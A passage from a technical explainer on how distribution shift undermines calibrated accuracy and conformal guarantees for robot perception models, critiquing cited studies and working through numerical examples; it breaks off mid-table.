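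The model checker can't detect a mismatch between the labelled images and the deployment, and raising the accuracy to the power *N* magnifies the resulting error in accuracy. If accuracy in deployment were 95%, the guarantee would fall from 88% to 77% for five answers and from 8% to 0.6% for 100.

The assumption that *P* = *Q* is stronger than necessary. The model only has to be at least as accurate in deployment as on the labelled images, and it may well be, even on a street that looks quite different. But a team that can't assume *P* = *Q* needs other evidence of the model's accuracy in deployment.

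Yang and colleagues' wording is also incomplete, because it mentions only the images. Two collections can contain the same images with different labels, so the image-label pairs have to match as well. Bhatt and colleagues state their version for pairs. Conformal prediction needs a slightly weaker condition, exchangeability, which means that the labelled pairs and the new pair are equally likely to occur in any order.

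### Driving thresholds on a robot arm

Yang and colleagues reused the thresholds of 0.45 and 0.2 from the road crossing for a robot arm that clears red blocks off a table and must leave the yellow ones. They also reused the probability of 0.975, and the arm's guarantee of 92.7% is based on it.

The 0.975 was measured on Argoverse. It would apply here only if street scenes and pictures of blocks on a table came from the same distribution, and they clearly don't. The objects, distances, lighting, camera and phrases all differ. The arm's rule depends on telling yellow blocks from red ones, and a test on crosswalks, traffic lights and cars doesn't measure that.

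The figure of 92.7% is therefore unsupported, and could be too low or too high. Blocks on a bare table fill much of the image and are probably easier to recognise than a distant traffic light, but a warm lamp might make yellow blocks look orange. The thresholds are also doubtful, since Soon and Hsieh found that scores depend heavily on the object's size and the phrase's wording.

A proper test would have needed only 300 independent photographs of yellow blocks, since no errors on that many would be enough to show an error rate below about 1%.

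Bhatt and colleagues, including Yang and Topcu, handled the same change better in their later project. They had calibrated their method on images from the driving simulator Carla. Before using it for tabletop tasks, they recalibrated it on 622 new images from three camera views. Their guarantee for the table then needs only the much more plausible assumption that later images of the table resemble those 622. Several views of one arrangement aren't independent images, however. Bhatt and colleagues illustrate the result with one successful task, dropping a block into a bowl, but don't report the model's accuracy on the table.

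### Three kinds of shift

The distribution of images and answers can be split in two ways:

*P*(*x*, *y*) = *P*(*x*) · *P*(*y* | *x*) = *P*(*y*) · *P*(*x* | *y*)

Here *P*(*y* | *x*) is the probability of an answer given the image, and *P*(*x* | *y*) is the probability of an image given the answer. Researchers classify shifts by which of these parts changes.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example at the crossing |
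|---|---|---|---|
| In appearance (covariate shift) | *P*(*x*) | *P*(*y* given *x*) | The labelled images show dry streets, and the robot also works in rain |
| In how common each class is (label shift) | *P*(*y*) | *P*(*x* given *y*) | Half the labelled images show a green light, but only 5% of the robot's do |
| In what a label means (concept shift) | *P*(*y* given *x*) | Possibly *P*(*x*) | The annotators counted a green arrow for turning cars as "green" |

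A shift in appearance can raise or lower recall and the false-positive rate, and the team needs images from the new conditions to measure the effect. If only the class frequencies shift, those two rates stay the same, but precision changes by an amount the team can calculate.

A shift in a label's meaning changes which answers count as errors. Suppose a model gives 378 "green" answers and 360 of them agree with the labels, for a precision of 95.2%. If 20 of those 360 images show only a green arrow, the controller can rely on just 340 of the answers, so the precision for its purposes is 89.9%, even though the images and the model's outputs are the same.

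Real deployments usually combine these shifts. Moving from a car's camera to one on the pavement changes the viewpoint, the share of green lights and which signal applies. Xu, Xie and Chen (2025) point out in *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* that most methods for correcting conformal prediction handle only covariate shift, although more general shifts are more common in practice.

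### When green lights are rarer

If a share *π* of the images show a green light, the model's recall is *r* and its false-positive rate is *f*, then

precision = *πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

The detector from the red-light example has a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.0156. Its precision depends on *π* as follows:

| Share of images with a green light | Precision | Chance that five "true" answers are all right, if independent |
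|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.3% | 92% |
| 10% | 87% | 48% |
| 5% | 75% | 24% |
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% |

If 5% of images show a green light, a thousand images include 50 green lights, and the model classifies 45 of them as green. It also classifies about 15 of the other 950 images as green, so about a quarter of its "green" answers are wrong.

The team can estimate *π* for the robot's images without labelling any. The share of images that the model calls green is *s* = *πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*, which gives *π* = (*s* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*). If the model calls 6% of the robot's images green, about 5% of all the robot's images are actually green.

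This works only if *r* and *f* are the same as on the labelled images. Suppose only 2% of the images from the new streets show a green light, and many green shop signs raise the false-positive rate to 4.3%. The model will again call 6% of the images green, so the formula will again give 5%, but the precision will be 30% instead of 75%. Calculating the share of green lights from the signals' timing would avoid this problem.

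### How the controller changes its own images

The share of green lights in the robot's images also depends on what the robot does. Suppose a light alternates between 20 frames of red and 20 frames of green. A fixed camera would record equal numbers of red and green frames. The robot arrives at a random moment and leaves as soon as the model reports green. If it arrives on red, it processes about ten red frames on average, but usually only one green frame.

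Only about one frame in six then shows a green light, and precision falls from 98.3% to about 92%. Since the robot acts on one "green" answer at each crossing, it starts about one crossing in 13 on red. The original precision would suggest one in 60. (Both figures assume independent errors.)

Changing a threshold changes the mix of images again. If the team raises the true threshold and recall drops to 50%, the robot needs about two green frames per crossing, and the share of green frames rises to more than a quarter. A labelled set that matched the robot's images before the change may no longer match them.

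*Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) describes a four-legged robot that had to cross a room without hitting any chairs, using a detector that draws three-dimensional boxes around obstacles. If a team corrects the detector using images recorded along the robot's usual routes, the robot then takes different routes and films the chairs from new angles, so the correction may no longer be valid. The paper calls this closed-loop distribution shift.

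Their solution is to calibrate for the worst position in each room:

1. Collect a few hundred rooms that are representative of the deployment, with the true positions of the obstacles.
2. In each room, run the detector from many possible robot positions.
3. Find how much its boxes have to grow to cover every obstacle from all of those positions. This is the room's score.
4. Apply conformal prediction to the scores, with one score per room.

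The result holds for any route through the sampled positions, but only if new rooms come from the same distribution as the calibration rooms.

Dixit and colleagues aimed for safety in 85% of rooms and compared the worst-case method with one that averages over positions. The worst-case method enlarged the boxes by 0.73 metres and the averaging method by 0.02 metres. In 30 real arrangements of chairs, the robot was safe in 90% of trials with the worst-case method, but it hit a chair in half of them with the averaging method. Thirty trials are too few to confirm that the worst-case method reaches 85% (the 95% interval for 27 successes is 73% to 98%), but they are enough to show that the averaging method missed the target.

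The same idea would work at the crossing. For each crossing in the labelled set, the team would find the highest "green" score among red frames taken from every place the robot might stand. It would then set the true threshold at the highest of these scores. With 199 crossings, the chance that a new one has any red frame above the threshold is at most 1 in 200. This holds however long the robot waits, provided the frames cover the conditions it will wait in.

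Robots that take another image when they are uncertain have a related problem. Bhatt and colleagues' robot keeps taking images until the value for one reaches 0.7, so it acts only on a selected subset of its images. In a confusing scene, each attempt is another chance for a wrong answer to pass. If that chance is 5% and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one wrong answer passes in ten attempts is about 40%.

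*Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) notes more generally that a robot's observations resemble a time series whose distribution can change, which invalidates the standard conformal guarantee. Newer methods keep adjusting as data arrive, but they guarantee only the long-run error rate, not the rate at each step. This guarantee is of limited use when a single serious error may disable the robot.

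### How much accuracy a shift can cost

The total-variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event *A*:

TV(*P*, *Q*) = max |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)|

Let *P* be the distribution of images and correct answers in the labelled set, and *Q* the distribution in deployment. The total variation distance TV(*P*, *Q*) is the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. A wrong answer from the model is one such event, so the error rate in deployment can exceed the error rate on the labelled set by at most TV(*P*, *Q*). *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) gives the same limit for conformal prediction. If the prediction sets contain the right answer 90% of the time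 on labelled images and the distance is 0.05, they contain it at least 85% of the time in deployment.

Suppose 10% of the labelled images and 30% of the robot's images were taken at night, and the two sets are otherwise alike. The distance is then 0.2. If the model is wrong on 1% of day images and 16% of night images, its error rate is 2.5% on the labelled set and 5.5% in deployment. The bound is 22.5% because it doesn't use the measured night-time error rate, so it has to cover the case where the model is wrong on every additional night image.

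The bound applies to the share of all images on which something goes wrong, not to precision, which is the share of "true" answers that are correct. If the share of images showing a green light falls from 5% to 1%, the distance between the distributions is 0.04, but precision can fall from 75% to 37%. Yang and colleagues' 98.3% is a precision, so it too could fall by far more than the distance suggests.

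Simeone and Romano give a version for labelled images from several sources, in which each image *i* has its own distance TVᵢ from the deployment and its own weight *w*ᵢ. For independent images, the sets contain the right answer with probability at least

1 − *α* − 2 Σ *w*ᵢ TVᵢ.

Suppose half the images are from last month, at a distance of 0.01, and half are from last summer, at a distance of 0.10. With equal weights, the guarantee falls by about 11 percentage points. If the recent images get 90% of the weight, it falls by only about 4 points, but it then depends mostly on half the images.

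### Why the distance is hard to estimate

In the day and night example, we could calculate the distance because we knew the only difference between the sets. With real images, we can't calculate it by counting how often each image occurs in each set, because hardly any image occurs twice. Two random halves of one dataset have no images in common, so counting would give them a distance of 1, even though they come from the same distribution.

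Sorting the images into groups, such as "rain at night", and comparing the sizes of the groups would miss every difference within a group. Correia and Louizos say that estimating the distance is impractical without the densities, which are formulas for how probable each image is under *P* and *Q*. Nobody has such formulas for photographs of streets.

Correia and Louizos work with the model's scores instead, which are single numbers and much easier to compare. In the conformal method from the last section, the score was *s* = 1 − *q*(right answer), where *q* is the model's probability for an answer. With labels for some deployment images, the team can compare the distribution of *s* on the two sets and calculate an upper limit on the loss of coverage, averaged over all error levels. They also derive limits for a single error level, which a controller would need.

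Without labels, the team doesn't know which answer is right, but it does know the score of every possible answer. If the model gives probabilities of 0.90 for green, 0.08 for red and 0.02 for off, then *s* is 0.10, 0.92 or 0.98. Taking the lowest value for every image gives one distribution, taking the highest gives another, and the true distribution lies between them. The resulting limit is always valid, but it can be very loose. For this image, the range runs from 0.10, if the model is confidently right, to 0.98, if it is confidently wrong.

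### Checks that need no labels

Most checks that compare the labelled images with images from the deployment can show that the two sets differ, but not that the model is equally accurate on both.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test | A difference in image features | Changed meanings, rare conditions, the harm done by a difference |
| Classifier that separates the sets | A minimum for the total-variation distance | The same, and any difference the classifier fails to learn |
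| Comparison of scores | A change in the model's confidence | Wrong answers with ordinary scores |
| Labelling a sample of deployment images | A change in accuracy, whatever the cause | Rare errors and conditions outside the sample |

A two-sample test calculates how unlikely the observed difference between two sets would be if both came from the same distribution. For images, a network first turns each one into a short list of numbers.

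Two image sets can easily differ even when they nominally come from the same distribution. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small labelled images, and CIFAR-10.1 is a newer test set nominally drawn from the same distribution, yet models often do worse on it, according to *Likelihood Ratio Tests by Kernel Gaussian Embedding* (2025). *AutoSciDACT* (2025) mentions earlier two-sample tests that found strong evidence of a shift between the two, and its own comparison uses 8,500 images from CIFAR-10 and 1,500 from CIFAR-10.1. The difference is likely to be much larger for a robot team whose labelled images come from another camera, another city and another group of annotators.

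Such a test usually produces a *p*-value, which is a poor measure of how large a difference is. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several tests on synthetic data. A standard kernel test gave the same *p*-value, 0.016, for a small local difference and a large general one.

Their preferred method is to train a classifier to tell the two sets apart:

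1. Mix equal numbers of labelled and deployment images and note which set each one came from.
2. Train a classifier on part of the mixture to predict the set.
3. Measure its accuracy *a* on the rest.

If the classifier's accuracy is *a*, the total-variation distance between the two distributions is at least 2(*a* − ½). On Lu and colleagues' synthetic data, the classifier's accuracy was 49.9% when the distributions were identical, 53.1% for the local difference and 64.9% for the general one. Ignoring sampling error, the last two accuracies imply distances of at least 0.06 and 0.30.

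The formula gives the exact distance only for the best possible classifier. With any other classifier, an accuracy of 50% may mean that the two sets of images are identical or that the classifier is too weak to separate them. The method therefore gives only a lower limit on the distance, but the team's guarantee requires an upper limit.

The classifier can also separate the sets by something harmless, such as the lens, the image compression or a timestamp in the corner. If a team compared Argoverse with images from a robot on the pavement, the classifier would probably tell them apart nearly every time. The accuracy bound would then be useless, even if the grounding model worked equally well on both sets.

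In that case it is more helpful to examine which images the classifier separates most easily. Lu and colleagues look for groups of similar driving scenarios in which the classifier's average output is far from ½. If a robotics team does this and finds that the groups are wet streets at night, it knows which images to collect next.

*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) distinguishes tests on a window of images from scores that rate how unusual each image is. A single-image score may detect a dirty lens, but it can't show that green lights have become rarer, because each image looks normal on its own.

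A check that compares only images cannot detect a difference between what the labels mean and what the controller needs them to mean. For example, if the annotators counted green arrows as green lights but the controller must not, the labelled images can still match the deployment images perfectly.

### A Q-Q plot of correct predictions

Bhatt and colleagues also used their Carla calibration on real streets. They justified this by arguing that the simulated and real images are identically distributed. Their evidence is a Q-Q plot, which pairs each quantile of one distribution with the same quantile of another, such as the median with the median. If the distributions are the same, the points lie on the diagonal.

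They plotted CLIP's confidence scores for the Carla images against its scores for the real ones and judged the match by how close the points were to the diagonal. But they used only the scores of correct predictions, so the plot doesn't show how often the model was wrong.

Suppose CLIP chooses between two answers and gets 95% of 1,000 objects right in Carla, but only 60% of 1,000 on real streets. If the scores of its correct predictions have the same distribution in both settings, every point still lies on the diagonal despite the drop in accuracy.

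Conformal prediction would do just as badly. A team that wants sets containing the right answer 90% of the time puts the cut-off where 900 of the 1,000 Carla objects pass. With two possible answers, every wrong prediction has *s* above 0.5 and every correct one has *s* below it, so those 900 are all correct predictions and make up 94.7% of the 950 correct predictions. On real streets, 94.7% of the 600 correct predictions pass and none of the wrong ones do. The sets then contain the right answer only 57% of the time, even though the Q-Q plot is perfect.

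Even a plot of all the scores couldn't prove that the labelled and deployment images have the same distribution, because very different images can have the same score. Matching score distributions would be enough for the conformal guarantee if the scores were the values of *s* for the right answers, including in cases where the model was wrong.

Bhatt and colleagues must have known the right answers for the real images, because they picked out the correct predictions. They could therefore have compared CLIP's accuracy on the two sets directly, which would have been simpler and provided much stronger evidence.

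They also cite their planner's results on 50 real street scenes, where its plans satisfied the driving rules with a probability of over 95% after fine-tuning on simulated data. This is evidence that the planner transfers, but it doesn't measure how often CLIP recognises objects. They report an average perception value of 0.842 on these scenes, or 0.936 if the robot may take further images. Those values come from the Carla calibration, so they can't be used to check that calibration.

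### Labelling a sample of deployment images

The most direct check is to have people label some of the robot's own images and compare the model's answers with the labels. If the labellers use the controller's definitions, this catches all three kinds of shift at once, and the team doesn't have to estimate any distance.

A small sample is enough to detect a large drop in accuracy. Suppose the error rate on the labelled set was 2.5%, and the team will investigate if it finds more than ten errors in 200 deployment images:

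| Error rate in deployment | Chance of finding more than ten errors |
|---|---|
| 2.5% (unchanged) | About 1% |
| 5% | About 42% |
| 10% | About 99% |

The team would therefore miss a doubling of the error rate more than half the time. If it knows which error is dangerous, it can focus on labelling images where that error could occur. For the crossing, the team can estimate precision directly by labelling 200 images that the model classifies as green, since a random sample of 200 may include only a dozen of these.

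The sample has to be random within the conditions the robot will work in. If staff choose images that look interesting, the measured error rate will be wrong, probably too high. If they take all the images from one week in June, they will miss snow, low winter sun and the roadworks that start in September.

A small real sample can also make simulated images safer to use. Simeone and Romano describe a method that combines three prediction sets:

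1. The team calibrates on simulated and real images together, at its target miss rate *α*.
2. It calibrates on the real images alone at a looser rate, *α* + *ε*. This set is the guardrail.
3. It calibrates on the real images alone at the target rate *α*.
4. For a new image, it keeps every answer in the combined set or the guardrail set, then drops those that are not in the set from step 3.

Because the final set always includes the guardrail set, its miss rate is at most *α* + *ε*, however unrealistic the simulator is. With *α* and *ε* both at 5%, the worst case is 10%, and the guardrail needs as few as nine real images. If the simulator is good, the result is close to what a much larger real set would give. Bhatt and colleagues could have protected their Carla calibration this way, though the real images would still have to match the deployment.

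### Reweighting the labelled images

If the team knows how the deployment differs from the labelled set, it can give more weight to the labelled images that are underrepresented. The weight of an image is *w*(*x*) = *q*(*x*) / *p*(*x*), its probability in deployment divided by its probability in the labelled set. The estimated error rate is the total weight of the wrong answers divided by the total weight of all answers.

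In the earlier example, night images make up 10% of the labelled set and 30% of the deployment. Each night image gets a weight of 0.3 / 0.1 = 3, and each day image gets 0.7 / 0.9 = 0.78. The weighted error rate is

0.1 × 3 × 16% + 0.9 × 0.78 × 1% = 5.5%,

which is the true rate in deployment. Conformal prediction can use the same weights when it sets the cut-off.

Lu and colleagues state two conditions for reweighting to work. First, every kind of situation in the deployment must also occur in the labelled set, a condition called overlap. If the set contains no snow, reweighting cannot correct for snow in the deployment. Second, the expected result for a given situation must be the same in both. For a grounding model, this requires that the labels keep the same meaning.

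*Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (Marques and Berenson, 2026) illustrates the need for overlap. Its method predicts how a robot will move on different surfaces and calibrates the predictions with data from other places that look similar. The guarantee can cover icy roads only if the robot has already driven on some ice, though not necessarily on every icy road. The method also calibrates separately for different groups of situations. A crossing team could do the same by setting separate thresholds for day and night, so that each guarantee would hold within its own group even if the robot started working more at night.

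Large weights make the estimate less precise. A common measure of this loss is the effective number of images, (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*². With 1,000 labelled images, 100 of them taken at night, the weights above give an effective number of about 690. If only ten were taken at night, the night-time error rate would be estimated from those ten alone, each would need a weight of 30, and the effective number would fall to about 105.

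Lu and colleagues limit this problem by capping the weights and reweighting only the regions where they have found a difference. They show that, with ideal weights and a large sample, reweighting improves the estimate if the square of the error it removes is larger than the variance it adds. When the shift is small, not reweighting may be better.

In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested reweighting on text. Their system sorts users' requests by intent and answers only when its score is above a threshold. They set the threshold so that at least 90% of the answers should be right, then raised the share of requests that fit none of the known intents to 30%. This changes how common each class is, as a fall in the share of green lights would.

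| Method | Precision | Share of requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Old threshold | 75.3% | Not given |
| Exact weights | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| Weights estimated by a classifier | 86.7% | 68.7% |

Exact weights restored the precision, but the system then answered fewer than half the requests. With estimated weights, it answered more but missed the 90% target. A robot team would usually have to use estimated weights, because it rarely knows the exact ones.

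The trade-off would be similar at the crossing. With a true threshold of 0.45, precision falls from 95.2% to 77% when the share of green lights falls from 40% to 10%. Of the thresholds in the last section's table, only 0.65 would keep precision above 95%, but the robot would then recognise only half the green lights.

Priye and colleagues also tested a shift that reweighting can't correct. They kept the requests the same but made some of the system's confident right answers wrong, so only the link between input and label changed. Since *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) are equal, every weight is 1 and the threshold doesn't change. When they changed 5% of these answers, new labels restored the precision to 91.3%, with the system answering 51.7% of requests. At 10%, no threshold passed the test even with new labels, and the system stopped answering.

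Small changes of this kind are also hard to detect. Priye and colleagues ran a monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic, and it detected a 2.5% change within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

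## What happens to tested models when conditions change

When a robot's images differ from the labelled ones, three things can go wrong with its grounding model:

- Its accuracy falls.
- Its confidence stops tracking its accuracy, so wrong answers score as high as right ones.
- Its errors change type, for example from missed objects to boxes in the wrong place.

The controller treats middling scores as uncertain, so it can stop the robot from acting on a wrong "green" with a middling score, but not on one with a high score.

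### Unfamiliar styles and street scenes

COCO-O is a test set with the same 80 categories as COCO, the collection of everyday photographs, but in six other settings: sketches, cartoons, paintings, tattoos, handmade objects and bad weather. Zhang and colleagues compared 15 open-vocabulary detectors on both sets, without extra training for COCO-O. These are the mean average precision scores, out of 100, for six of them:

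| Detector | COCO | COCO-O | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOEv11-L | 45.1 | 18.8 | 42% |
| YOLOEv8-L | 45.4 | 19.8 | 44% |
| YOLO-Worldv2.1-L | 46.0 | 27.3 | 59% |
| RT-DETR-World-S+ | 45.0 | 39.4 | 88% |
| OV-DEIM-L | 45.9 | 43.3 | 94% |
| RT-DETR-World-B | 47.2 | 46.2 | 98% |

The first five detectors are within a point of each other on COCO, but on COCO-O the best of them scores more than twice as high as the worst. The COCO-O score pools all six settings, so it doesn't measure how a detector does in rain specifically. It also counts objects that few robots will ever need to detect, such as dogs in tattoos.

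Street scenes are closer to what the crossing robot sees. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, mainly studied images altered on purpose to make a model fail, but they also ran 11 models on unaltered ones. Every image showed exactly one person, and a model was right if its box overlapped the true one by at least half. The familiar images included 155 from COCO. The new ones were 999 street scenes that Waymo, the robotaxi company, recorded from moving cars.

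| Model | COCO | Waymo scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO, base | 100.0% | 90.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 99.4% | 90.3% |
| Grounding DINO, tiny | 97.4% | 89.8% |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | 96.1% | 87.8% |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | 97.4% | 86.7% |
| YOLO26s | 95.5% | 75.5% |
| YOLO-World | 96.1% | 75.2% |
| YOLO11s | 96.1% | 74.5% |
| RT-DETRv2 | 94.2% | 65.8% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 94.8% | 51.1% |
| InternVL3-2B | 98.7% | 27.6% |

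All 11 models lost accuracy, by between about 8 and 71 percentage points. Image size may explain some of the difference. Liang and colleagues shrank the images to 448 × 448 pixels for the five general vision-language models, which leaves few pixels showing a distant pedestrian. But Qwen3-VL-2B was given the same small images as InternVL3-2B and lost only 9 points.

### Blur and low resolution

The effect of bad image quality is hard to isolate with real photographs, because a foggy street and a clear street usually differ in other ways too. Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Onion*, avoided this problem by degrading COCO images with motion blur, the shimmer of hot air, or pixelation (shrinking the image and enlarging it again so that fine detail disappears). Any loss of accuracy then has to come from the degradation.

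| Detector | Clean | Pixelated | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-Worldv2-L | 45.4 | 10.1 | 22% |
| GLIP-T | 46.6 | 26.2 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO-T | 48.5 | 29.3 | 60% |
| MM-Grounding-DINO-L | 53.0 | 37.6 | 71% |
| GLEE-Lite | 53.7 | 26.9 | 50% |
| GLEE-Pro | 61.7 | 51.8 | 84% |

Detection worsened most for small objects. Detectors performed well on images with one or two objects and got steadily worse as the number rose to about ten. Surprisingly, overlap between objects made hardly any difference. Mentioning the low resolution in the prompt did not help.

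These patterns can make a robustness test too easy. On ODinW-13, a group of 13 detection datasets, the detectors kept about 60% of their score under strong pixelation, nearly twice the share they kept on COCO. But about half the images in ODinW-13 contain a single object, compared with 12% in COCO, and only a tenth of its objects are smaller than 32 × 32 pixels, compared with 42% in COCO. A pedestrian signal across a wide road is small and surrounded by other objects, so the COCO figures are probably the better guide.

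### Printed tools on a robot's table

Tavella, Drinkwater and Cangelosi (2025), in *Fake or Real, Can Robots Tell?*, changed the objects instead of the image quality. They placed ten real tools and ten 3D-printed plastic objects under a camera on a robot arm and had eight general vision-language models describe each object. They compared the descriptions with a person's using CIDEr, which scores agreement with human wording from 0 to 10.

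All eight models had lower average scores on the printed objects than on real tools. Qwen 2.5 VL, the best on those tools, fell from 1.43 to 0.60, and BLIP-2 fell from 0.94 to 0.13. In one mistake, Mistral 3.1 described a black plastic wing nut as a chocolate with a light brown filling.

Tavella and colleagues attribute the drop to the change in texture, colour and material. But their two sets also contain different kinds of object, and only adjustable wrenches, hammers and screwdrivers appear in both. Six of the ten printed objects are nuts or bolts, and the real set has none, so the models may simply be worse at recognising nuts and bolts.

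The sets are also very small. Scores varied so much between objects that Qwen's drop is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. On ROUGE, a simpler measure that counts shared words, four of the eight models did better on the printed objects. Printing copies of the same ten tools would have given a much clearer answer.

### Predicting the loss from familiar images

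Accuracy on a familiar test set only roughly predicts accuracy in new conditions, so robot builders cannot rely on it alone.

Pathak and colleagues found an approximately linear relation between a detector's accuracy on clean images and the share of that accuracy it keeps on degraded ones. Most of the exceptions were fine-tuned detectors, meaning ones trained further on a particular dataset. But detectors with similar clean accuracy can still differ widely on degraded images. GLEE-Lite and MM-Grounding-DINO-L, for example, are less than a point apart on clean images and almost 11 points apart on pixelated ones.

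Zhang and colleagues' figures show a similar pattern. Within each family of detectors, the larger versions did better on both COCO and COCO-O. Across all 15 detectors, the correlation between the two scores is 0.64. A team could therefore rely on COCO scores to choose between sizes of one detector, but not to choose between families.

The correlation between the models' COCO and Waymo scores is just 0.21. It rises to 0.79 without InternVL3-2B, which was among the best three on COCO and by far the worst on Waymo scenes. A team can't know whether its model is a similar exception until it tests the model on street scenes. The COCO scores are also too close together to be much use for ranking, since the best and worst of the 11 models differ by nine images out of 155.

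The crossing robot's builders would need to know the model's accuracy even if they had a perfect ranking, because the guarantee depends on that accuracy. If the accuracy of the controller's answers equalled the figures for the tiny version of Grounding DINO, the guarantee for five answers would be 88% with the COCO figure and 58% with the Waymo figure.

### How much broad pretraining helps

Some detectors lose very little. RT-DETR-World-B scored one point lower on COCO-O than on COCO. It gets its image features from DINOv3, a general-purpose image encoder already trained on a broad range of images, which Zhang and colleagues kept frozen while they trained the rest of the detector. The encoder may explain the small drop, but they didn't test the same detector on COCO-O with a different encoder, so other parts of the design may also have contributed.

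Adding more detection data seems to help less. OV-DEIM-L, YOLO-Worldv2.1-L and YOLOEv8-L all learned detection from the same two collections, yet they scored 43.3, 27.3 and 19.8 on COCO-O. Pathak and colleagues trace most of the difference between detectors to the image encoder. Detectors with similar encoders lost similar amounts, regardless of the rest of the network. Under pixelation, robustness had a correlation of 0.68 with model size but only 0.35 with pretraining dataset size. Four versions of MM-Grounding-DINO-T, each trained on a different mix of datasets, kept 58% to 61% of their score.

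The two studies are compatible if a detector's ability to handle changed conditions depends mainly on its encoder, including whatever the encoder learned before detection training. In that case, knowing which encoder a detector uses is more useful to a robot builder than knowing how many labelled boxes it was trained on.

Later training on a narrow set of images can undo the benefit. Pathak and colleagues fine-tuned GLIP-T on BDD-100K, a collection of driving images, in two ways. One changed the whole network of 232 million parameters. The other left the network frozen and trained an add-on of 2.4 million parameters, which adjusts the encoder's features and shares information between its layers. They then tested both versions on other images, including DAWN, a set of driving scenes in bad weather:

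| Test images | Before | Whole network fine-tuned | Add-on only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD-100K | 31.4 | 66.4 | 55.2 |
| DAWN, all weather | 33.8 | 36.0 | 36.1 |
| DAWN, rain | 40.5 | 36.4 | 41.3 |
| DAWN, fog | 32.6 | 31.6 | 34.0 |
| COCO | 46.6 | 3.0 | 33.4 |

Fine-tuning the whole network doubled the detector's score on BDD-100K but almost destroyed its ability to find everyday objects. It also made the detector slightly worse in DAWN's rain and fog, although BDD-100K contains rainy and foggy scenes. A delivery robot with the fine-tuned detector might get better at finding cars but stop recognising doors. The add-on gained less on BDD-100K but did at least a little better than the original detector on all the driving images in the table.

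### When confidence stops tracking accuracy

A fall in accuracy is less dangerous if the confidence scores fall with it, because the controller then waits more often. The results for printed tools suggest that the scores may not fall. Tavella and colleagues also calculated CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to measure how well a description matches the image. The models averaged between 0.29 and 0.32 for real tools and between 0.28 and 0.31 for printed ones. A robot that accepted every description above a fixed CLIPScore would have accepted about as many descriptions of printed tools as of real ones, even though the descriptions of printed tools had much lower CIDEr scores.

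Another automatic measure, GPTScore, uses a language model to grade a description against one written by a person. LLaVA 1.6 received one of the better GPTScore marks for describing a plastic bolt as a firearm. In both cases a separate model graded the descriptions, so these results don't show whether the models that wrote them were less confident.

*BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) tested confidence signals more directly on a simulated robot arm that moves groceries. A vision-language-action model proposed a movement, and the system added random noise to make several variants, then picked the one that looked best. *BOKBO* counted a movement as unsafe mainly if it used more force than an expert would.

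Two signals that require nothing extra, the model's own confidence in the movement and the amount of disagreement between the variants, had no useful correlation with safety (−0.05 and −0.01), even under ordinary conditions. Both had a correlation of 0.98 with the amount of noise the system had added, so they were measuring that noise. When the variants came from the model's own probabilities instead of added noise, the correlation between confidence and unsafe movements strengthened to −0.25, which is still weak.

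### A calibrated limit that held and then broke

Singh and colleagues trained a small network to predict unsafe movements from the camera images, the task and the movement itself. They used labelled runs to set the level of predicted risk above which the robot refuses to move. They aimed for no more than 5% of the movements it carried out to be unsafe, compared with 8.6% without refusals.

They divided their data at random many times, calibrated on one part and tested on another. Then they changed the conditions between calibration and testing:

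| Test condition | Unsafe share of movements (median) | Tests within the 5% limit | Share of movements carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in calibration | 2.7% | 86% | 78% |
| Different temperature setting | 4.1% | 81% | 71% |
| Different objects | 3.8% | 78% | 69% |
| Different set of tasks | 4.4% | 79% | 72% |
| More noise than in calibration | 8.7% | 34% | 84% |

Singh and colleagues write that the limit held under four shifts, but their results list only the three in the middle rows. In those three, the robot refused more often than usual, which offset part of the change. With extra noise, the risk score stopped responding to the danger, so the robot refused less often than usual even as the unsafe share more than tripled.

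Calibration had covered noise levels up to 0.20. Above that, the unsafe share exceeded the limit by a gradually increasing amount, reaching 5.4% at a noise level of 0.21, 6.3% at 0.22 and 11.2% at 0.30. Singh and colleagues recommend calibrating on a somewhat wider range of noise levels than the robot is likely to encounter.

Even with no change in conditions, 14% of the tests exceeded the 5% limit, which the medians don't show. This may be partly because the method limits unsafe movements as a share of all decisions, including refusals. If the robot moves in 78% of decisions, 5% of all decisions is 6.4% of its movements. Conformal prediction has the same weakness when a controller acts only on prediction sets with a single answer.

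The calibration also didn't carry over to another robot model. When Singh and colleagues trained the risk predictor with one model, OpenVLA-OFT, and used it on another, π0-FAST, only 42% of the tests stayed within the limit. When they trained and calibrated it for π0-FAST, 84% did.

New tasks also caused problems. When the predictor was trained on seven tasks and tested on three others, the median unsafe share was 5.2% for tomato sauce, 5.7% for milk and 9.4% for ketchup. All three figures are above the 5% limit, although the paper reports the limit as met for tomato sauce and milk.

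All of this took place in simulation, with noise in the robot's movements rather than its images, so the percentages don't indicate how a traffic-light detector would perform. But a detector's refusals can also become rarer when conditions leave the calibrated range, so a team can't count on them as a warning.

### When the type of error changes

Even if a model's error rate stayed the same in new conditions, the controller could become less safe because the errors were of a different kind. Liang and colleagues studied this with the images that they had altered to make each model fail. They sorted the failures by whether the model drew no box at all or drew one in the wrong place. The table shows the share of failures with no box:

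| Model | Familiar images | Waymo scenes |
|---|---|---|
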